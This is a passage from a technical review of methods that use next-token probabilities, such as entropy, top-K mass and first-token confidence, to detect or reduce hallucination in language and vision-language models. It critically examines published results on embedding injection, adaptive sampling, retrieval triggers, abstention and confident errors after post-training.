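The preprint has "min" where this formula has "max", which must be a misprint, because with "min" the weight would be zero at every mass below β and negative above it. The decoder would then do nothing at the risky steps and subtract the context embedding at the confident ones. The preprint's description of β also contradicts the formula. Fazli and colleagues write that too small a β keeps injection active at confident steps and too large a β ends it too early, but in the formula, raising β extends injection to steps with higher mass. For example, with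 α_max at 0.40 and a mass of 0.50, the weight is 0.17 if β is 0.70 and 0 if β is 0.35.

They also tried a weight that falls linearly as the mass rises, and InstructBLIP hallucinated more with it. But the linear weight is lower than the cosine weight everywhere between 0 and β (0.20 instead of 0.28 at a mass of 0.35), so it injected less overall. The result may reflect the amount of injection rather than the shape of the curve.

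### Does the signal improve on constant injection?

The main test uses CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program finds the objects that a caption mentions, matches synonyms, and compares the list with the objects that annotators marked in the image. CHAIR reports the share of captions that mention at least one absent object and the share of all object mentions that are false. If ten captions mention ten objects each, and the only errors are five false mentions in one caption, the scores are 10% and 5%.

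Fazli and colleagues had the three models describe 500 photographs in detail. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

| Model | No injection | Fixed weight | Dynamic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2 | 35.2 | 34.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 55.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 | 26.0 | 26.4 |

Injection accounts for most of the reduction in hallucination, and the signal adds little. Averaged over the three models, the fixed weight lowers the share of captions with a hallucination from 47.9% to 31.2%, and the dynamic weight lowers it to 30.9%. Compared with the fixed weight, the dynamic weight produced six fewer captions with a hallucination for LLaVA-1.5, one fewer for InstructBLIP and two more for LLaVA-NeXT.

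The comparison is useful because the fixed weight was the average of the dynamic weights, so both versions injected about the same amount overall and differed mainly in where they injected it. If anything, the design favors the dynamic version, since the researchers tuned its settings and derived the fixed weight from them.

On CHAIR's other score, the share of false mentions, the signal made a clear difference only for LLaVA-1.5. Its share fell from 17.6% to 13.8% with the fixed weight and to 10.9% with the dynamic one. For the other two models, the results with fixed and dynamic weights were within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

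CHAIR doesn't penalize omissions, so a decoder can improve its score by making the model mention fewer objects. AMBER also measures coverage, the share of an image's objects that the caption mentions.

| Model | Hallucinated captions, no injection | Fixed | Dynamic | Coverage, no injection | Fixed | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 53.5 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 |
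| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.1 | 27.3 | 25.0 | 50.4 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.3 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 60.4 |

The dynamic version had the lowest share of hallucinated captions for all three models, but its lead over the fixed weight was only 0.8 to 2.3 points. The strongest evidence for the signal comes from LLaVA-NeXT, where the fixed weight reduced coverage by 2.8 points and raised the share of false object mentions from 9.3% to 10.0%. The dynamic weight kept coverage almost unchanged and lowered the share of false mentions to 8.6%. On a third test, in which GPT-4 graded answers to 96 difficult questions about images, the hallucination rates of the two versions differed by no more than two percentage points, or about two questions.

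Where the dynamic version did better, it may have spared the model some harm merely by skipping function words such as "the", which depend little on the image, rather than by finding the hallucinations. A stricter test would shuffle the weights that the dynamic version used in a caption among that caption's steps. If hallucinations stayed as rare, the mean top-K mass would not be identifying the right steps. Another useful test would replace the mean top-K mass with a score from the output alone, such as entropy.

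### Where and at what cost the trigger fires

Fazli and colleagues point out that several competing methods, like dynamic CEI, need two passes per token, and describe dynamic CEI mainly as a diagnostic tool. Static CEI needs only one extra pass per caption, so it looks like the better choice for most purposes.

The trigger also needs separate settings for each model. β is 0.70 for InstructBLIP, 0.55 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.35 for LLaVA-NeXT, and the maximum weights are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.17 respectively. A mass of 0.40 therefore produces a weight of 0.25 in InstructBLIP, 0.10 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0 in LLaVA-NeXT. The level of mean top-K mass that counts as dangerous differs between models, and tuning the trigger for a new one would require test images and a way to count hallucinations.

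A larger gap in the evidence is that Fazli and colleagues compared mean top-K mass only for object names, but the decoder applies it to every token, including commas and "the". In their example, the mass at "There" is 0.11 and the weight is close to its maximum. The decoder writes "The" instead, which avoids the hallucinated sentence.

"There" is neither true nor false of an image. Its mass may be low only because a sentence can begin in many ways, and the object-name data can't show whether low mass at the start of a sentence predicts that the sentence will be false. The swap could still help, because "There are" often introduces another object. The benefit would then come from making the model list fewer things, which could lower coverage.

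The researchers let the model continue without injection from every point where CEI had changed the top token, to see what each change prevented. They observed that the changes often came just before a hallucinated phrase. This is suggestive, but they illustrate it with selected examples. Counting how often CEI also changed the start of true phrases would show how selective CEI is.

### Sampling from fewer candidates

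Instead of changing the distribution, as CEI does, a sampler can consider fewer candidates when the risk is high. Nucleus sampling normally uses the same total probability, p, at every step. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lowers p where the predicted risk of hallucination is high and raises it elsewhere.

They start from the problem that a distribution can be flat because the model doesn't know a film's screenwriter or because many words could begin the next sentence. To tell these cases apart, they compare models of different sizes from the same family. Where the flatness reflects missing knowledge, larger models should have lower entropy. Where many continuations are acceptable, size should make little difference. They trained a small model with 70 million parameters to predict how entropy falls with size at each point in a text, and to extend the curve to an infinitely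 large model. The sampler then sets

p = exp(−R/T)

where R is the writing model's predicted entropy minus that of the infinitely large model, and T adjusts the overall level of caution.

Suppose T is 2 and the writing model's predicted entropy is 2.0 at two steps. At the first step, the infinitely large model would have an entropy of 0.4, so R is 1.6 and p is 0.45. At the second, it would have an entropy of 1.8, so R is 0.2 and p is 0.90. The sampler is strict at the first step and permissive at the second, although the writing model is equally uncertain at both.

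Chang and colleagues tested the method by having Pythia-6.9B continue thousands of factual and nonfactual prompts and checking the results against Wikipedia. At the same level of diversity, the method produced more factual text than ordinary nucleus sampling. A version that lowers p whenever the writing model's own entropy is high did worse, which suggests that a flat distribution alone is a poor guide to when to lower p.

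But part of its disadvantage comes from noise in the large model's entropy values. The small model's predictions are smoother, and replacing the actual entropy with the predicted entropy improved the results considerably, even without an estimate for an infinitely large model. The full method sets p using a forecast that had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual entropy, and never uses the writing model's actual distribution for this.

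Human raters compared continuations of 100 prompts. Overall, they preferred REAL sampling in 29.5% of comparisons and nucleus sampling in 17%, and the rest were ties. The overall preference for REAL sampling was significant, but the preference on factuality alone, 26% to 20.5%, was not. REAL sampling increased decoding time by about 11%, far less than CEI's second pass does.

Narrower sampling helps only if the top candidates are better than the ones it removes, and it has no effect on greedy decoding, which already takes the top token. It can also make the output worse. In Akarlar's experiment with the capital of Myanmar, 17 of 20 sampled completions were false, so a narrower sampler might well have removed the correct answer.

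*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) scores each candidate token and rejects those that score below 0.4. The score is 0.6 times the similarity between the candidate's internal state and the average state of the accepted tokens, plus 0.4 times the candidate's probability. A candidate with a similarity of 0.7 therefore passes however improbable it is, while one with a similarity of 0.5 needs a probability of at least 0.25.

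The decoder then groups the accepted tokens into segments, rewrites weak segments, and returns "cannot answer" if the result still scores too low. With Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure raised the average F1 score across seven datasets, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, from 28.3 to 51.0. The best competing method reached 34.7. The procedure also includes special prompts and repeated attempts, so we can learn little from these averages about how well token probability works as a trigger.

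### Feeding forward a blend of candidates

A decoder can also postpone choosing a token. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Uncertainty*, studied models that write out their reasoning about an image before they answer. They found that entropy tends to be high at transition words such as "because", "however" and "wait", and that hallucinations often follow these words. Their method, Latent Entropy-Aware Decoding (LEAD), avoids committing to one token when entropy is high.

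Normally, the program converts the chosen token into a vector, its embedding, and feeds this to the model as the next input. At a high-entropy step, LEAD feeds in an average of the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

ẽ = Σ p(v) × e(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

When entropy is high, LEAD feeds the model a probability-weighted mix of token embeddings instead of a single token. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times that of "right", so later computation can use both possibilities. When entropy falls, LEAD goes back to single tokens.

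LEAD identifies high entropy by comparing the current value with the entropy at the last switch between the two modes, instead of using a fixed threshold. To prevent constant switching, it requires a minimum stretch of ordinary decoding before the next blend (128 tokens worked best) and allows at most five switches by default.

At the start of each blended stretch, LEAD also adds a "visual anchor", the average embedding of the special tokens that mark where an image begins, continues and ends in the input. The anchor makes up 40% of the blend in the best-performing setting. Because the tokens' embeddings are the same for every image, the anchor contains no information about a particular picture, although it may lead the model to attend to the picture more.

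On MMHalu, a hallucination test scored from 0 to 6, LEAD raised the scores of five models by 0.17 to 0.28 points. R1-Onevision-7B improved the most, from 3.52 to 3.80. Xu and colleagues report this as a 4.7% gain, measured as a share of the six-point scale.

Most of that gain came from the anchor. With the blend but no anchor, R1-Onevision scored 3.59, only 0.07 above ordinary decoding. In Vision-R1-7B, the blend alone accounted for 0.05 of the 0.25 gain. The blend's share was larger on Bingo, another hallucination test, at a little under half of the gain in both models. As in CEI, much of the benefit seems to come from drawing the model back to the image.

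Using entropy to switch between modes gave better average scores than blending throughout or never blending. LEAD also adds the anchor only when entropy has risen, but these experiments include no version that adds it at random or regular intervals, so it is unclear whether high-entropy steps are the best places for it.

### Stopping weak attempts

When a model can try a problem many times, a decoder can abandon an attempt when confidence is low. Fu and colleagues do this with the windowed confidence score described earlier. For each problem, the model first completes 16 attempts, and the decoder records the lowest windowed score in each. It then sets a threshold that only about the best tenth of these attempts would pass in the strict setting, or about nine-tenths in the lenient setting. The decoder ends any new attempt as soon as its windowed score drops below the threshold.

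Each completed attempt counts as a vote for its answer, with more confident attempts weighted more heavily. Sampling stops when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or after 512 attempts.

Fu and colleagues tested three models on four mathematics competitions, with a plain majority vote over 512 attempts as the baseline. The strict setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens. Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve combinations of model and competition, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest rise was from 69.8% to 77.6%, for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, and the largest fall was 0.9 percentage points. The lenient setting used 19% to 59% fewer tokens and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.6 points.

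Some of the savings come from easy problems rather than from the confidence trigger. If the first 16 attempts already agree, the method generates nothing more. The trigger may favor short attempts, the problem Mallappa found in scores based on the lowest window.

An imperfect trigger does less harm in this setting because, if the decoder wrongly abandons a good attempt, other attempts can still supply the right answer. A model that writes a single caption or reply has no other attempts to fall back on. The tests also concern wrong answers in mathematics rather than unsupported claims, and Fu and colleagues name confident but incorrect reasoning as a key limitation.

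### Looking something up

If a model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, searching for the fact is a more direct remedy than rearranging probabilities. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt. Searching takes time, and irrelevant passages can mislead the model, so triggering a search only when necessary could improve both speed and accuracy.

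*L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) gives the model a short summary of a document and measures average entropy over the first tokens of its answer. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program retrieves three detailed passages and the model starts again. On 500 reading questions with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, average entropy was 1.72 for correct answers and 2.20 for errors. One threshold avoided 26% of searches and gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 77.8% when the program always searched. The difference is nine questions, too few to establish a real loss. A comparison with skipping the same share of searches at random would show how much the entropy trigger contributed.

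*Retrieval as a Decision*, by Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), compares several triggers for retrieval. Their method, TARG, has the model write a 20-token draft without documents. One version of the trigger uses the draft's average entropy, and another uses the gap between the two highest logits. If the draft looks uncertain, the program adds five passages from Wikipedia before the model answers. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and, in brackets, the share of questions that led to a search.

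| Questions | Never search | Always search | Entropy trigger | Gap trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.8% | 67.6% | 74.4% (52.4%) | 83.8% (0.1%) |
| PopQA | 35.2% | 24.8% | 28.8% (76.0%) | 36.6% (10.8%) |
| NQ-Open | 53.8% | 48.6% | 55.4% (13.2%) | 57.6% (0.8%) |

Always searching reduced accuracy on all three sets, so the passages were often unhelpful. The entropy trigger fired on more than half of the questions in two sets and reduced accuracy on both. Wang and colleagues explain that models trained to follow instructions have sharper distributions, which narrows the range of entropy and makes it harder to tell questions apart.

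Retrieval can't explain most of the accuracy gain from using the gap trigger instead of never searching. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points, but the program searched for only 0.1% of questions, which can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, and the program searched for 0.8% of questions. Some other difference between the runs must account for the rest, so these figures are not evidence that the trigger chose the right questions.

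A separate analysis examined the questions that the gap trigger flagged, which made up 16% to 30% of each set for Llama. On TriviaQA, searching corrected a wrong answer for 2.6% of all questions and spoiled a right one for 15.2%. On PopQA the figures were 9.8% and 20.0%, and on NQ-Open 5.8% and 10.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, searching corrected more answers than it spoiled only on NQ-Open.

The gap did track errors, since accuracy without retrieval fell as the score rose. But retrieval can fail to help even when the model is likely to get a question wrong. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?*, a 2025 comparison of 35 methods, also found notable discrepancies between how well uncertainty measures recognized what a model knew and how much they improved its answers when used to trigger retrieval. The 27 general-purpose measures performed about as well as the eight methods designed for retrieval,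 with less computation.

Checking repeatedly during an answer makes the trigger fire too often. When Wang and colleagues let TARG recheck as the model wrote, it searched far more often with little gain in accuracy. They also tested FLARE, an earlier method that searches when the model is about to write low-confidence tokens. Their version, limited to one search per question, searched on 98% to 100% of NQ-Open questions. Even a good answer is likely to contain at least one uncertain token, so a threshold that works for a single check can be far too sensitive when a decoder applies it at every step.

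### Withholding the answer

The simplest response to uncertainty is to withhold the answer. A program can let the model finish its answer, then calculate a confidence score and show the answer only if the score is high enough. The check happens after the answer is complete, but the delay is small for a short answer.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence scores in this role using three models and three sets of factual questions. Every method had to answer the same share of questions, because a method that withholds more answers will usually make fewer errors. On average, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong when the score was the answer's log-probability, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL, which trains the model itself to abstain.

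Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the program withholds 30 answers. If it selects them by log-probability, 59.5% of them, or about 18, would be wrong. That would leave about 22 errors among the 70 answers shown, an error rate of about 32%. If it selects them by semantic entropy, 84.6%, or about 25, would be wrong, and the error rate would be about 21%. Withholding 30 answers at random would leave the error rate at 40%. In this example, log-probability lowers the error rate less than half as much as semantic entropy does, although it takes almost no computation.

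Log-probability describes only the tokens in the answer, so the result doesn't apply directly to top-K mass or first-token confidence. Gabriel and Wang found that first-token confidence matched a sampling-based score on short questions. First-token confidence might do better in this role.

Further training can weaken such signals. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models to answer more accurately, the models' own confidence scores often became less informative. A classifier trained on internal states largely kept its ability to detect wrong answers if the researchers retrained it on the new model. A threshold for any probability score would also need rechecking after each model update.

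*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also found that a trained selector outperformed a filter based on calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers on average, with fewer errors among them. The study did not establish that this advantage carries over to other question sets.

Models also abstain without an external filter, and their choices can follow their measured confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Google's Gemma 27B, then gave it the option not to answer. The model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. If that confidence is well calibrated, the model still answered some questions it was more likely to get wrong than right, so a higher external threshold could make it more cautious.

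## Why can a concentrated distribution still be wrong?

A likely continuation isn't always true, so even a calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often it is right, produces some confident hallucinations (false outputs that it gave a high probability). If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with a probability of 0.95 each, about 50 are wrong, and that score can't be used to tell which ones.

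Those 50 errors could all be about facts the model never learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) tested whether models also make confident errors on questions they can answer.

### Confident errors on known facts

They counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling. They then asked the same question after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students named Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the text contains small spelling mistakes. A missing fact couldn't explain a wrong answer, just as it couldn't with Jiang and colleagues' reworded prompts.

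The Alice and Bob version describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer the questions, so a wrong answer could be a reasonable prediction of what Bob would say. The child version doesn't have this problem.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (top-K mass with K = 1, since greedy decoding picks the most likely token), the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy over repeated samples. For each measure, they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes when sorting equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain.

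These percentages are shares of errors only. With Mistral-7B and the child prompt, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability above the 0.5 threshold. That test had only 691 errors against 18,916 correct answers, so confident errors on known facts made up about 0.7% of all answers.

For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors, so they were not random. The least confident errors also overlapped, by 23%, so most of this consistency has little to do with confidence. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the most confident errors overlapped by 36% and the least confident by 14%, a larger difference.

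Some of the published examples are doubtful. When asked to name the measure of how many species an area contains, Gemma-2-9B first answered "biodiversity" and then, after the child prompt, "species richness". The study counts the second answer as a hallucination, although it is the standard ecological term. In another example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched from "hydrogen chloride" to "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. Both answers begin with "hydrogen", so a high first-token probability may be weak evidence of which gas the model will name.

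*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), tested the division between known and unknown facts by adjusting the models' internal states to favor correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% on known facts but by less than 8% on unknown ones. The difference supports the claim that the models had stored the correct answers to at least some of the questions they got wrong.

### How many errors look like correct answers?

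In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged the probability that a model assigned to its correct answers on a set of questions, and called any wrong answer with a probability above that average a "delusion". This method counts confident errors without testing what the model had learned.

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers above the average | Confident errors as a share of all answers |
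|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 7.3% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 5.8% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 28.7% | 13.0% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 39.1% | 38.2% | 14.9% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8% | 27.6% | 17.1% |
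| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 31.7% | 15.6% |

A program that applied this high threshold would withhold every correct answer with a below-average probability and still show 21% to 38% of the wrong ones.

The larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors were confident. As a share of all answers, confident errors fell in three of the four comparisons and rose in the fourth. *Position* (Geva Pipek, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in factual question answering and argues that most progress has come from models storing more facts rather than from better separating the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

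To look for causes, Xu and colleagues also trained models on questions about invented entities, so that earlier knowledge couldn't interfere. Confident errors became more common when they mixed false answers into the training data, especially when those answers were concentrated on the same few alternatives rather than scattered. One would expect this from training that rewards prediction, because a model can learn to predict a repeated false answer as easily as a repeated true one.

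Confident errors also occurred without false data. Some matched the answers to similar questions in the training set. Removing those questions and retraining the model reduced confident errors from 0.7% to 0.1% of answers and raised accuracy from 93.2% to 96.2%. A model can therefore give a high probability to a false answer because that answer is correct for a question that looks almost the same.

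### When spellings split the probability

A model can also choose a wrong answer while giving considerable probability to the right one. Yeom and colleagues measured this in short answers. For each question, they listed the correct answer's accepted names and their common spellings, took the first token of each, and added up the probabilities of those tokens at the answer step.

In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Together with rarer variants, these tokens total 0.501. But greedy decoding chooses "Mos", which begins "Moscow", because its probability of 0.312 is higher than that of any one of those tokens.

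The top-1 probability here is only 0.312, but with K = 4 the top-K mass is at least 0.80.

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) on 3,000 questions each. They counted the wrong answers that came from distributions with at least 0.2 probability mass on the possible first tokens of the right answer.

| Model | Wrong answers | At least 0.2 on the right answer's tokens | Of these, first token also wrong |
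|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,671 | 466 (17%) | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,262 | 589 (26%) | 128 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

The share rises with model size in both families, from 16% to 41% for Qwen and from 16% to 47% for Llama. Instruction tuning isn't required for a high share, since the base versions of the two largest models reached 42% and 40%.

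If split spellings were the main problem, a decoder could fix it by adding up their probabilities before choosing. Yeom and colleagues tried this with the 50 most likely tokens. It corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of the cases where the first token was wrong in the two largest base models, and only 2.4% and 1.8% in their instruction-tuned versions.

Grouping helps so little because the large instruction-tuned models rarely split the right answer's probability across several spellings as in the Saint Basil's example. In the median case, one token held at least 99% of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token had about one and a half times the right answer's total, so combining all the right answer's spellings would not have put it ahead.

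When the first token was wrong, its average probability also rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 across the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 across the Llama models. In base models, it stayed near 0.30. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning sharpens the model's choices, both right and wrong. The Qwen trend does not isolate the effect of size, because the 72-billion-parameter model belongs to an older generation than the other four.

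A probability of 0.57 is well short of certainty, partly because of how the cases were selected. In every case, the right answer's tokens had a probability of at least 0.2, so the wrong token could have at most 0.8.

### Did the models know the answer?

Yeom and colleagues interpret the 16% to 47% as cases in which larger models "misfire" on facts they have learned. The main problem with this interpretation is that in about 80% of these cases, the model's first token could also begin the right answer. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, although it may come almost entirely from Adam Levine.

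Suppose the right answer is "Adam Smith", but the model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.90 and then gives "Levine" 0.95. The measure assigns the right answer 0.90, although the probability of generating "Adam Smith" is at most 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.045. Yeom and colleagues concede that in such cases their measure can't distinguish belief in the right answer from commitment to another phrase with the same beginning.

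Cases in which the first token was itself wrong are better evidence, but they made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers. Even in these cases, some of the probability counted toward the right answer may belong to other answers, because a token such as "Saint" can also begin the name of another cathedral.

The labels are another reason for doubt. Yeom and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it doesn't match any accepted name as a substring. But they give "George Washington Carver" as an error where the right answer is George Washington, and an ordinary substring test would accept it because it contains the right answer. The same is true of their examples "New York Times" for New York and "Saint Petersburg Beach" for Saint Petersburg.

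Yeom and colleagues also report surprisingly low accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 36.4% of their questions, drawn from TriviaQA and an open version of Natural Questions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 75.2% on TriviaQA and 50.6% on Natural Questions. If it had matched even the lower score on Yeom and colleagues' questions, over 400 of the 1,908 answers labeled wrong would have been right. Different prompts and question samples may explain part of the gap, but the labeling rule may also have rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

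Such mistakes could cause part of the rise with model size. Larger models give more correct answers, usually with high probability on the right tokens. If the rule rejects a fixed share of correct answers, larger models will have more false "errors" of this type. Manually checking a few hundred cases per model would show how much of the trend remains after these mistakes are corrected.

The position of the answer is also uncertain. The analysis assumes that instruction-tuned models begin with the answer, but according to the study, the smaller Qwen models usually begin with "answer" or "The". The 0.77 average mentioned earlier for full-sentence responses is also in doubt because, according to an appendix, the right answer's tokens have almost no probability in hallucinated cases.

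The measure can't detect hallucinations during generation because it needs a list of correct answers in advance. Without that list, a program could still group the leading tokens by meaning, but it couldn't identify the correct group.

### How post-training changes confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then turn it into an assistant (post-training). Post-training often uses example answers followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. According to Yeom and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training with RLHF made its calibration substantially worse.

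The two kinds of training reward different probabilities. Suppose the right way to complete a sentence is "Paris" in 70% of cases and "Lyon" in 30%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative log-probability of the correct word. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of q, the average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61 in natural logarithms. At q = 0.95 it is 0.93, so overconfidence is costly. Now suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for the right word and 0 for the wrong one. The average reward is

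0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 1, so the reward favors writing "Paris" every time, even though that answer is right in only 70% of cases. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, and the results fit this account. The base model and a version trained on example answers were both trained with a log-probability penalty, and they were better calibrated. A third version, also trained on preferences between pairs of answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

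Training on example answers can also make a model overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that several open models are overconfident after instruction tuning when tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It attributes this to differences between the tuning examples and the test questions, since probabilities that suit the examples may not suit the test.

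Reward models, which score responses during RLHF, can make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favor confident responses regardless of correctness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks create a similar incentive. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

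A poorly calibrated probability can still work as a warning signal. If post-training raised every answer's probability without changing their ranking, a higher threshold would work as well as the old one. Simhi and colleagues found that errors on known facts had higher first-token probabilities after instruction tuning. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had at least 0.9. A threshold chosen for the base model would fail on the tuned one, but this comparison alone doesn't show that a new threshold would fail too.

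Yeom and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that instruction tuning also makes the generated token's probability less useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones. AUROC was lower in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version for all four Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B, by 0.005 to 0.072. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 0.776 to 0.705. The other four Qwen pairs don't allow a fair comparison, because their base versions tend to begin with line breaks instead of an answer. The doubts about the labels apply here too, but the same labelling rule was used for both versions of each model.

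### Errors that no threshold can catch

A threshold can separate errors from correct answers only if their scores differ. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated a group of errors whose scores barely differ from those of correct answers. They asked each model a question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

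A model can meet this standard without giving any answer a probability close to 1. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a false answer and 0.2 to the true one. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, so the chance that all 15 samples are false is about 40%.

Tan and colleagues compared four ways of detecting such errors in four models on the question sets TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). The table shows the range of AUROCs.

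| Score | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier using internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's states added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on these self-consistent errors, since the researchers selected them because the samples agreed. The selection also favors errors with high token probability. Still, the errors are real, and their number stayed about the same or rose slightly as the Qwen and Llama models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

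When right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that withholds 80% of the wrong answers also withholds 80% of the right ones. This happens when the model has learned a falsehood as firmly as its facts. It also happens at any step where the right and wrong answers share a token, because a high probability for "Adam" fits both Adam Smith and Adam Levine. Top-K mass also misses cases where a few competing answers have similar probabilities, which entropy or top-1 probability could flag.

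The classifier results suggest that a model's internal states contain some evidence about these errors that its output probabilities lack. Layer-wise top-K mass might capture part of that evidence if probability concentrates on confident errors only in late layers, but none of these studies measured layer-wise mass. The classifiers were also less reliable when Tan and colleagues trained them on one question set and tested them on the other, with the AUROC for self-consistent errors falling to between 0.69 and 0.79.

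A second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Xu and colleagues therefore showed an answer only if other models supported it. With the strictest rule, Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 7.3% to 1.2% of questions, but its correct answers also fell from 69.3% to 31.1%.

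Retrieval worked better in the same study, where adding 20 relevant passages to each prompt reduced confident errors to 2.6% and raised accuracy to 88.2%. But in the TARG experiments, always adding five passages made a Llama model of the same size less accurate on TriviaQA, so the benefit depends heavily on what the search finds. A trigger based on concentration would also skip the search when the model is confidently wrong, because its distribution is already concentrated.

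## Why can a flat distribution be harmless, and how many alarms are false?

A model can have a flat next-token distribution even when none of the likely continuations is false. Suppose that the five most likely tokens at each of two steps have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02:

- After "The composer was born in the village of", the tokens begin the names of five villages, and at most one of them is right.
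- After "One animal that lives in the desert is the", the tokens are "camel", "fox", "lizard", "snake" and "rat", and any of them will do.

The top-5 mass is 0.50 both at the first step, where the model lacks a fact, and at the second, where it can choose freely among true answers. If the tails also match, entropy, first-token confidence and every other score based only on the sorted probabilities will be identical. Telling the two steps apart requires other information, such as the words themselves, more samples or a second model.

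Ordinary text often allows several acceptable next tokens. A sentence can begin in many ways, and a comma, a full stop or "and" can follow a finished clause. Synonyms split probability between them, much as different spellings of one answer do. A request for a poem or a list of ideas allows many choices at many steps. Two or three synonyms barely lower top-K mass, but the start of a sentence can spread probability over dozens of tokens.

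### Several right answers

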